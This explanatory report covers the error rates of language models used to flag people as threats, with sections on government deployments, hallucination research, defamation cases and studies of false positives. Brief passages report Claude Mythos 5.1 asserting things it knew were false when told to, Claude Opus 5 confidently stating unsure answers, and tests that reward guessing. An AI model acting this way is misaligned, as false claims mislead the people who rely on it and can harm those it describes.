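# Error rates of language models that label people as threats, and the harm of false positives at scale

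## What does it mean for a language model to label a person as a threat?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The same program can summarize a police file, translate a post or answer a question about ten thousand emails, so governments and companies have begun to use it for work that once needed a human reader, including deciding whom to suspect. A language model labels a person as a threat when its output marks that person as possibly dangerous, fraudulent or in need of investigation, giving someone a reason to act or look further. Such an output is usually called a flag.

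The consequences vary widely. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an analysis of the US military's use of language models, mentions refused immigration benefits, extra questioning at the border, a visit from an officer, and a watchlist entry that the person has almost no way to challenge. Most of the uses on public record are less direct than the machine verdict that the word "label" suggests, and the indirect uses are harder to check.

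### One file, four roles

Peter Novak is a fictional person with an ordinary kind of file. He is 26, Slovak, and working on a doctorate in chemistry at an American university. His file contains a post he wrote one Friday night about a volleyball match ("we are going to destroy Ohio tomorrow"), a Nevada arrest record for a different Peter Novak born in the same year, an anonymous tip that he keeps chemicals at home, and his lease. He is harmless, but a language model could help make him a suspect in four ways.

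The simplest label is a score. An official gives the model a person's file and asks for a number from 0 to 100, and anything above a threshold, such as 70, counts as a flag. Novak gets 82. Perhaps the volleyball post raised the score, the model gave the anonymous tip as much weight as it would a police report, or the agency set the threshold so low that half the campus would exceed it. Human readers also mistake harmless posts for threats. In 2012, according to EFF, a digital-rights group, US border agents turned back an Irish citizen who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying.

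A summary is harder to recognise as a judgement, because the model condenses the file and an official decides what to do. Novak's summary might read: "Prior arrest, Nevada. Keeps chemicals at residence. Online threats against Ohio." Every phrase has a source in the file, but the summary is badly wrong. It attributes a namesake's arrest to Novak, omits the word "anonymous", and turns one joke into several threats. The model could also add something that appears nowhere in the file, an error that researchers call hallucination. The official formally makes the decision, but bases it on the summary and would have to open the original records to find these errors.

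In a search, nobody needs to suspect Novak beforehand. An analyst describes a kind of person, and the model looks for everyone who fits in, for example, the records of 200,000 students. Investigators have long had software that links records, but it mostly relied on shared identifiers such as a name or a telephone number. Just Security's example is FALCON-SA, a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, has used to link government and commercial databases. A language model can match records by meaning instead. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that a query about who is organising a protest can bring up someone who never wrote the word "protest" and whose name no analyst typed.

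So a query for students who "might turn violent" can bring up Novak and his volleyball. The description in the query is also a source of error. One of Just Security's sample queries is for people in a dataset who hold "unAmerican" views, and there is no list of correct answers to check the results against. A search can also match a text to the wrong author, which would attribute a stranger's opinions to Novak. Language models can identify an author from the substance and style of a text, and researchers have used them to match pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles.

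The fourth role is monitoring by the companies that run the models. Novak asks a chatbot how much phosphine, a toxic gas, a leaking cylinder would release. An automatic check on conversations flags his account. A reviewer who does not know that he is a chemist then has to choose whether to ignore the flag, close the account or call the police. The reviewer may have no evidence except what Novak typed.

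### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a flag on a person who is not a threat, such as Novak. A false negative is a real threat that the system does not flag. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats, and flags 48.

| | Real threats | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 40 (false positives) | 48 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 950 | 952 |
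| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The basic measures all come from this table:

- Prevalence is the share of the screened population who are real threats: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the system flags: 40 of 990, or about 4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are real threats: 8 of 48, or about 17%.

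Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the system sorts correctly, which here is 958, or 95.8%. Five out of six flags still fall on harmless people, so the accuracy figure could mislead a buyer into thinking that flags are nearly always right. Accuracy is high because 950 of the 958 correct results are harmless people whom the system did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would be useless but would score 99%.

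The same 40 people make up 4% of everyone harmless and five out of six of everyone flagged. The gap between these two figures widens as real threats become rarer.

Calculating error rates requires knowing whether each label was correct. An investigator can check a matter of fact, such as whose arrest record is in the file, but often nobody can check a prediction. Just Security points out that if a model flags a man who never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along or something may have stopped him. An attacker whom the model missed is also hard to classify, because the attack may have been impossible to foresee. An agency can count its flags, but it cannot tell from experience alone how many predictions of this kind were right.

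Sometimes the category itself is poorly defined. In August 2025 the Trump administration told officials at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles green cards and similar applications, to treat "anti-American" views as an "overwhelmingly negative factor" for some applicants. When CBS News asked the agency's director, Joseph Edlow, which views he meant, he pointed to what college campuses had allowed in recent years. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the same post meets that standard, and an error rate means little until someone decides which reader is right.

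### What governments are known to use

The firmest public evidence comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of ICE and USCIS, which has to publish an inventory of its AI systems. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the 2025 inventory, confirms that ICE has used language models to process tips submitted online since 2 May 2025. ICE bought these commercial models through Palantir, and they had no extra training on agency data. For each tip, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. DHS says the system helps analysts get the gist before they read the details and act faster on tips in urgent categories. The model mainly summarizes but also does some scoring, so a tip about Novak's chemicals would reach the analyst already summarized and possibly already in an urgent category.

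Another Palantir tool, ELITE, helps deportation officers extract information from rap sheets and warrants. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), it uses generative AI, the family of techniques that includes language models. The news site 404 Media learned from a copy of the user guide that ELITE puts potential deportation targets on a map, each with a dossier and a "confidence score" for the address (Hendrix, 2026, *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*).

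DHS treats neither tool as "high-impact", a status that would require extra risk checks. The federal definition covers AI uses whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS argues that ELITE only produces cleaned-up addresses. A model that scores people would usually meet this definition, but one that supplies the facts behind an official's decision may not, even though Novak's summary could harm him as much as his score. ICE's résumé-screening tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants, does have high-impact status. It is a confirmed case of a language model scoring people directly, though it ranks recruits and does not look for threats.

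FedScoop counted 46 active DHS uses of AI that were presumed high-impact until officials decided they were not. Hendrix found that more than 80% of the inventory's risk-management fields were empty, so outsiders have little information with which to judge the tools.

Several of the department's better-known systems are other kinds of software, so their failures are not evidence about language models. The "Hurricane Score" is a predictive risk model that estimates whether a person whom ICE is tracking outside detention will miss check-ins. Mobile Fortify compares faces and fingerprints with agency records. For social media, Customs and Border Protection has a search tool from the firm NexusXplore that combines text detection, translation and image recognition. The agency also uses Babel, a commercial product that helps it "identify potential threats", according to Brookings' *How tech powers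 immigration enforcement*.

Most of the evidence from police forces also concerns older methods. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, published during the Biden administration, describes monitoring tools that often rely on key words and phrases and so confuse threats with conversations about video games. Boston's police tracked posts by Black Lives Matter protesters and labelled online speech about Muslim religious and cultural practices "extremist" with no evidence of violence. The article suggests that language models might improve such tools, or that vendors might use the promise of improvement to sell them.

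The gap between suspicion and proof is widest in the screening of visa holders' social media. In 2017 ICE looked for machine-learning software that would draw probabilistic conclusions about visa applicants from their posts. It gave up in 2018 because no vendor could supply any, and spent $50 million over five years on manual review, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Off-the-shelf language models will now produce such conclusions on request.

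In March 2025, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* reported a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Officials have not said publicly what kind of AI the programme uses. Three unions have since sued, alleging that the government uses AI to watch the online speech of every visa holder in the country, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. The case is still in litigation.

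At a trial in July 2025, witnesses testified that a DHS "Tiger Team" chose whom to investigate mainly from lists on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that catalogues students and academics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court’s Ruling to Come* recounts that the team compiled about 200 reports from a list of 5,000 people. The institute's later *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* says that dossiers on five students repeated unvetted allegations. That is the error in Novak's summary, and the process described in the testimony did not require a language model to produce it.

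The number of people being screened keeps growing. The State Department began with student, exchange and skilled-worker visas and in March 2026 added religious workers, fiancé(e)s of citizens and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026). *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) relayed a media report that journalists would be added too. Applicants must open their accounts, but that requirement doesn't establish whether people or software read them. USCIS has said that its new vetting centre uses AI, which could mean anything from keyword filters to GPT-4.

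### The Pentagon agreements and the dispute over surveillance

In May 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promises faster "data synthesis" and better decisions, and adds that 1.3 million personnel had used the department's own AI platform within five months. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. The agreements establish that the military has the models, but not that it uses them to label people.

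Anthropic, which makes Claude, is not on the list because it disagreed with the Pentagon over that possibility. Claude was already running on classified systems under a pilot contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" instead, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

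Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a judge in Northern California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one in a parallel case. The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done, and that weighing such risks is up to the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

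The official position is that the restriction was unnecessary. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief technology officer says the law and the department's own policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says its agreement also bans it.

Critics answer that the effect of a ban on mass domestic surveillance depends on what counts as surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location history, and in June 2026 it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies hold that the warrant rule covers only data they compel a company to produce, so they buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.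 The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. On that reading, a contract that bans mass domestic surveillance would still let an analyst run a language model over the purchased records of millions of Americans to find people who fit a description.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, because a ban doesn't cover what its definition excludes. The wording doesn't establish whether the Pentagon runs such searches, and the Pentagon has not disclosed even how much data it buys. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up.

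## Why do language models say false things about real people?

The summary of Peter Novak's file attributed to him the arrest of someone else with the same name, but a model can also invent an arrest that appears in no record. These errors have different causes, so fixing one may not reduce the other. A separate problem is that a model can misjudge a person even when it gets every fact right.

### Facts too rare to learn

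Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that is good at anything that follows a pattern. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a person's birthday that way. If the birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

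In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. So many single mentions mean that many other birthdays are missing from the text. By an estimate that Alan Turing devised, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text faithfully will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements without having seen the date.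 Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of those statements will be false. The researchers conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

Their theorem, slightly simplified, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%.

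The paper argues more generally that writing true statements is harder for a language model than sorting true statements from false ones. A model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes when it sorts. In two of the paper's examples, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is true and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is false, but the wording doesn't show which is which.

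Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states one of its assumptions, that all statements missing from the training text are about equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for crimes, because most people have no serious conviction and a model that assumed innocence would nearly always be right. The theorem predicts how often a model will invent something about an obscure person, but not that the invention will be a murder.

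A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful, and they could reward it for declining to answer. According to the paper, the tests on which developers compete reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore score a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

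One remedy is to state a required confidence in the question and set the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it scores better by declining. The arithmetic shows that current tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from those tests.

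### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Chatbots often decline to answer, so something inside them must separate the names they can discuss from those they can't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They traced the model's answers to "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, then strengthened or weakened features to see whether the answers changed.

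Lindsey and colleagues tested a language model with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". When a user asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it produced an apology and no answer. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the answer "Basketball". When the researchers artificially turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model produced a seemingly random sport, such as chess in some trials.

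The same mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. So being slightly famous may be riskier than being unknown, because the model can recognise a person's name without having learned enough about them to answer correctly.

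Other models have similar features. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that track whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Adjusting these signals could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

These experiments are good evidence that recognition helps control guessing, because changing the features changed the answers. But they explain the guessing only in part. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features well beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

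A model may also confuse people who share a name, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the computer scientist at Berkeley. If a model responds mainly to the name, one person's fame could stop it from being cautious about everyone else with that name. This is an inference from the Batkin and Jordan experiments, which did not involve namesakes. It is worth testing because such errors could harm people who share a name with a notorious criminal.

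### Three invented criminal records

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the reply, two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020 (Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reproduces part of the text), and Holmen had murdered them, tried to kill a third son and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this happened, but the reply had his home town and the number and sex of his children right, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, a European privacy group that took up his case.

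Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives for a real crime behind the story and found none, so the model most likely invented it. Asking "who is" someone suggests that the person is worth writing about, and when newspapers write about an otherwise private person, the reason is often a crime. The details fit a plausible crime story, including the 21-year sentence, which is Norway's ordinary maximum. It is harder to explain how the true details got in, and noyb could not establish this.

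ChatGPT later began searching the web when users asked about people, and it stopped repeating the story. noyb nevertheless filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that the false information might remain in the model. Ireland's regulator was leading the case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late 2026.

The source of the false claims about Martin Bernklau is clearer. Bernklau had reported on trials at the district court in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In August 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it used his articles. Its answers described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Copilot also gave out his contact details, according to the AI Incident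 Database's *Martin Bernklau* entry.

Copilot accused Bernklau, a court reporter, of the crimes of defendants whose trials he had covered. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* suggests that the system confused him with the defendants, and Bernklau suspects the same. This explanation is convincing, even though the only evidence for it is Copilot's answers, because a model inventing accusations at random would be unlikely to pick several crimes from the person's own articles.

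This is a false association, a hallucination that ties a real person to an act, group or record that is not theirs. Bernklau's name had appeared beside those crimes for years, and little more than a byline might have shown that he was the reporter. A model can learn that a name and a crime belong together without learning how, and crime stories usually name the accused more than anyone else. heise online warns that the same error could affect lawyers and judges. It could also affect witnesses, victims or, in a search for extremists, a student who wrote a thesis about extremists.

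Microsoft could delete the entries only temporarily, and prosecutors declined to bring charges, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

ChatGPT wrongly described Brian Hood as guilty in a bribery case that he had reported. Hood once worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and told the authorities that bribes were going to foreign officials to win contracts for printing money. Nobody ever charged him with anything (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Australian Mayor Threatening Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Libel*). By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, and members of the public told him about ChatGPT's false claims, which included that he had served time in prison for bribery, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

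Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in what would have been the first defamation case over ChatGPT, but he had dropped the plan by early 2024. He told The Courier that "cost was a huge factor" and that suing would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. No court ruled on what had gone wrong. Such disputes continue. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a libel suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements from Google's AI tools.

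Each of these men learned of the error because he or someone he knew could read the answer, but Novak would probably never see the summary in his file.

### Errors with the documents in hand

An agency that screens people will usually give the model documents, which ought to reduce its need to guess, but the model may still use them incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, though the word was in the question and has one D. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in steps before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Better models and more careful reasoning can therefore remove some such errors.

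Merged identities are harder to correct, because the documents may not contain the answer. Suppose a database holds 600 people called Peter Novak, born over 60 years. On average, ten of them share each birth year, so a name and a birth year cannot identify one man. The Nevada record might give a height or an address that doesn't fit the chemistry student, and a careful model could detect the conflict. But if the record contains only the name and year, even a perfect reader could only report that the match is uncertain. And if a clerk's search has already put the record in Novak's folder, a model can summarise the folder accurately and still produce an accusation against the wrong man.

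A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. If a news report says that police charged a man with assault in 2021 and a court cleared him the following year, a one-line summary might read "charged with assault, 2021". That is true, so a checker who compares the summary with the article and looks only for false statements will pass it. The acquittal may also be in a different document that nobody gave the model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, reports that the company tracked "important omissions" separately from hallucinations when it audited its Claude Mythos Preview model. It would be sensible to track them separately in police files too.

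The wording of a request can also lead a model to say false things about a person. "What was Peter Novak convicted of in Nevada?" presupposes a conviction, while "Does this file show that Peter Novak has a conviction?" allows the answer no. People also accept false presuppositions. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson described a "semantic illusion" in which many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same term for language models.

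Lindsey and colleagues' work suggests one reason why models might be vulnerable. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active both when the model lacks information and when it corrects a mistaken premise in a user's question. If a familiar name suppresses those features, it could weaken both responses, and the model would be most likely to give a false answer when a question contains a false premise about someone it knows little about. The Hood affair may be an example. According to UTS (2024), ChatGPT said Hood was "involved in the payment of bribes" when asked about his role in the scandal. His role was that of whistleblower, but a question about someone's role in a bribery scandal suggests guilt.

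Official forms can also unintentionally bias a model toward accusing people. If a template has the heading "Criminal history", the model may write something under it even when the person has none. If the list of case categories in ICE's tip-processing tool has no entry for "nothing suspicious", the tool will classify every tip as a suspected offence of some kind.

Instructions from the organisation running a model can also lead it to state falsehoods. Anthropic found in its published tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it recognised as false when it rated the harm as low. A model might rate a false line in a summary as harmless even though that line could send an officer to someone's home.

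### How often models get people's facts wrong

OpenAI used to publish error rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly known answers. Its o1 model, from December 2024, answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, according to Anand (2025), who collected such figures from developers' reports. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its newer o3 model hallucinated on 33% and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, at 59%. If all these percentages refer to the full set of questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, so o3 was both right and wrong more often because it answered many more questions.

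OpenAI's next generation did far better on another test of facts about people. FActScore asks a model to write biographies and then checks the individual claims in them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing report that the company published with that model in August 2025, includes results both without web search and with it:

| Model | False claims without search | False claims with search |
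|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Even a model that gets only 1% of claims wrong will put at least one false claim in about 18% of biographies, if each biography contains 20 claims and errors are independent. At 3.7%, the figure is 53%. The subjects of FActScore have Wikipedia pages. Most people in a police or immigration database are much more obscure, so models probably make false claims about them more often than they did in the test.

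OpenAI found at least one major false claim in 4.8% of answers from the thinking version of GPT-5 and 22.0% of answers from o3 in real ChatGPT conversations with search available. Those conversations covered every kind of subject.

Reports from 2026 confirm the improvement but are less useful for estimating how often models make false claims about people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had complained of factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had flagged. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to error, and it warns against treating the results as error rates for ordinary use. The card's section on hallucinations has no separate figure for questions about people.

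Anthropic scores some of its factual tests by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so a wrong answer scores worse than no answer. On 100Q-Hard, a set of deliberately difficult questions that the company wrote for internal use and that are not only about people, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Because a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, guessing still raises the expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Few people would accept that threshold for writing "prior conviction" in someone's file.

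Newer models still guess at answers. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. When neither model could look anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones, the same pattern as with o1 and o3.

Hallucination rates from different tests are hard to compare, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific guess as a hallucination, including "I am not sure, but his name might be John" and even a correct guess. A test that accepts expressions of doubt would penalize that sentence less. The strict rule is safer for screening because someone copying the name into a form may leave out "I am not sure".

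### What search repairs

Search supplies facts that the model never learned. In the FActScore results, it removed about three-quarters of the false claims from o3 and GPT-5 and nearly seven-eighths from o4-mini. Search also seems to have ended the false story about Holmen, since there was no real crime to find.

Copilot uses web results to answer questions, but this did not protect Bernklau, because the web had many court reports under his byline. The more someone has written about crime, the more pages a search can return that mention their name alongside a crime. Searching for a common name has a different weakness, because the results can cover several people whom the model must then tell apart.

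Documents that an agency supplies have the same limits. They can stop a model from inventing Novak's address, but they can't correct an allegation that was false when someone wrote it down. A model that summarised the "Tiger Team" dossiers without hallucinating would still have passed on their unvetted allegations.

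## How often do language models misjudge people when the truth is known?

Language models are good at recognising files that contain nothing of interest, but much less reliable when a file contains something ambiguous. In tests on police logs, psychiatric interviews and criminal defendants, they mostly erred by reporting a problem that wasn't there. Researchers can measure such errors only where they can compare the model's answer with a careful human reading or a recorded outcome, so most of the evidence concerns illness, homelessness and reoffending.

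### Too many flags in police logs

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a language model read 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force for signs of mental ill health, drug misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The logs are rough notes that control-room staff and officers type as an incident unfolds. None of these vulnerabilities makes anyone a threat, but the task resembles ICE's tip processing, in which a model also sorts hurried notes about people into categories.

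The logs had to stay on a secure computer that could run only a small model, so the researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it on 10,000 sample answers from the larger GPT-4o-mini. They split long logs into segments and ran the model five times on each segment for each problem. A reviewer then checked 250 segments, and the researchers used the errors found there to correct the totals:

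| Any evidence of | Share of logs, according to the model | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Drug misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The model flagged 380 logs for drug misuse, but the corrected estimate is that only 150 contained evidence of it. Even if the model flagged all 150, the other 230 flags, about 60%, were wrong. Those 230 logs are about 8% of the logs without such evidence. The corrected estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 3.7% to 6.5% of all logs, but even at the top of that range about half of the flags were wrong.

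Many of the errors were simple. The model treated a stay in a hotel or hospital as a sign of homelessness, a hospital visit as a sign of mental illness, and drinking as drug misuse. When the model found no evidence, the reviewer agreed more than 96% of the time. Its most confident label, "strong evidence", was right in all 57 checked segments for mental ill health but in only 16 of 34 for drug misuse. A police force that acted only on "strong evidence" could not have known without checking that the label was reliable for mental ill health but not for drug misuse.

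Relins and Birks think the corrected totals are defensible but say that labels on individual incidents "should not be trusted". An analyst can subtract 230 false positives from a total without knowing which 230 logs they are. The study covers one force and one small model, and only one person did the checking. But the researchers had earlier found that several models without special training also produced too many flags on Boston police reports, so the problem probably isn't limited to this model.

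The force's own records were not a reliable alternative. Control-room staff had marked 34 logs as involving drugs, but the model found strong written evidence of this in only seven and no evidence in 11. The model also found strong evidence of mental ill health in 220 logs that staff had left unmarked. When the researchers read some of the disputed logs, they found that staff had marked prank calls and had left unmarked some logs that named a psychiatric condition. Some marks may reflect information from outside the log.

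### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can judge the same file differently on a second run. In the police study, only about half to two-thirds of the segments labelled "strong evidence" got that label in all five runs. Some segments got "none" in one run and "strong" in another. An official who ran the model once on Peter Novak's file would see only one answer and wouldn't know that another run might give the opposite one.

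Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, found greater instability when they asked models to rank homeless households in St. Louis by need. The models read real intake questionnaires, with questions about health, jail and where people slept. They compared households two at a time, and an algorithm turned the choices into a complete ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole process and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

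| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

When single adults were asked where they lived, the answer "car" had opposite effects on their positions in Llama's first and second rankings. The models' rankings had almost no relation to the scores that St. Louis officially used, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. The low correlations don't prove the models wrong, since critics say the official questionnaire is biased and too simple.

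The researchers therefore also compared the rankings with the help that households received. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that received intensive help above a randomly chosen one that did not. Ranking at random would score 0.5. For single adults, the official questionnaire scored about 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek between 0.51 and 0.52. For families and young people, the models and the official scores were all close to 0.5. Caseworkers' decisions depend partly on which housing is available that day, so no ranking of need could predict them very well.

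Larger models were more consistent on a simpler task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, ten hypothetical pairs of households and asked about each pair ten times. Each model mostly repeated its choice for a given pair, but the models disagreed about whom to favour. When the models saw only forecasts of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 chose the household at greater risk 94% of the time, while the others tended to choose the household at lower risk. Switching models could therefore change who an agency helps, even if both models are perfectly consistent.

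The worst instability comes from two small models released in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose them because confidential questionnaires could not be sent to an outside company's servers, the same constraint that Relins and Birks faced. Privacy rules make it hard to test the strongest models on real files, and neither study shows how a model such as GPT-6 Astra would have done.

### Comparisons with people and older tools

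Reoffending is a common test of risk prediction because arrest records later show, at least roughly, which predictions were right. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo to predict whether each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. The models received a short description of each defendant, including age, sex, current charge and earlier convictions. According to arrest records, 47.6% of the defendants reoffended within the two years.

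All three models predicted reoffending too often, and by different amounts for different racial groups. Ordinary people recruited online and COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, both predicted close to the right overall share of reoffenders. Even without training for this task, the models' average accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's. When the descriptions also included COMPAS scores or human predictions, the models improved and sometimes outperformed the human predictions.

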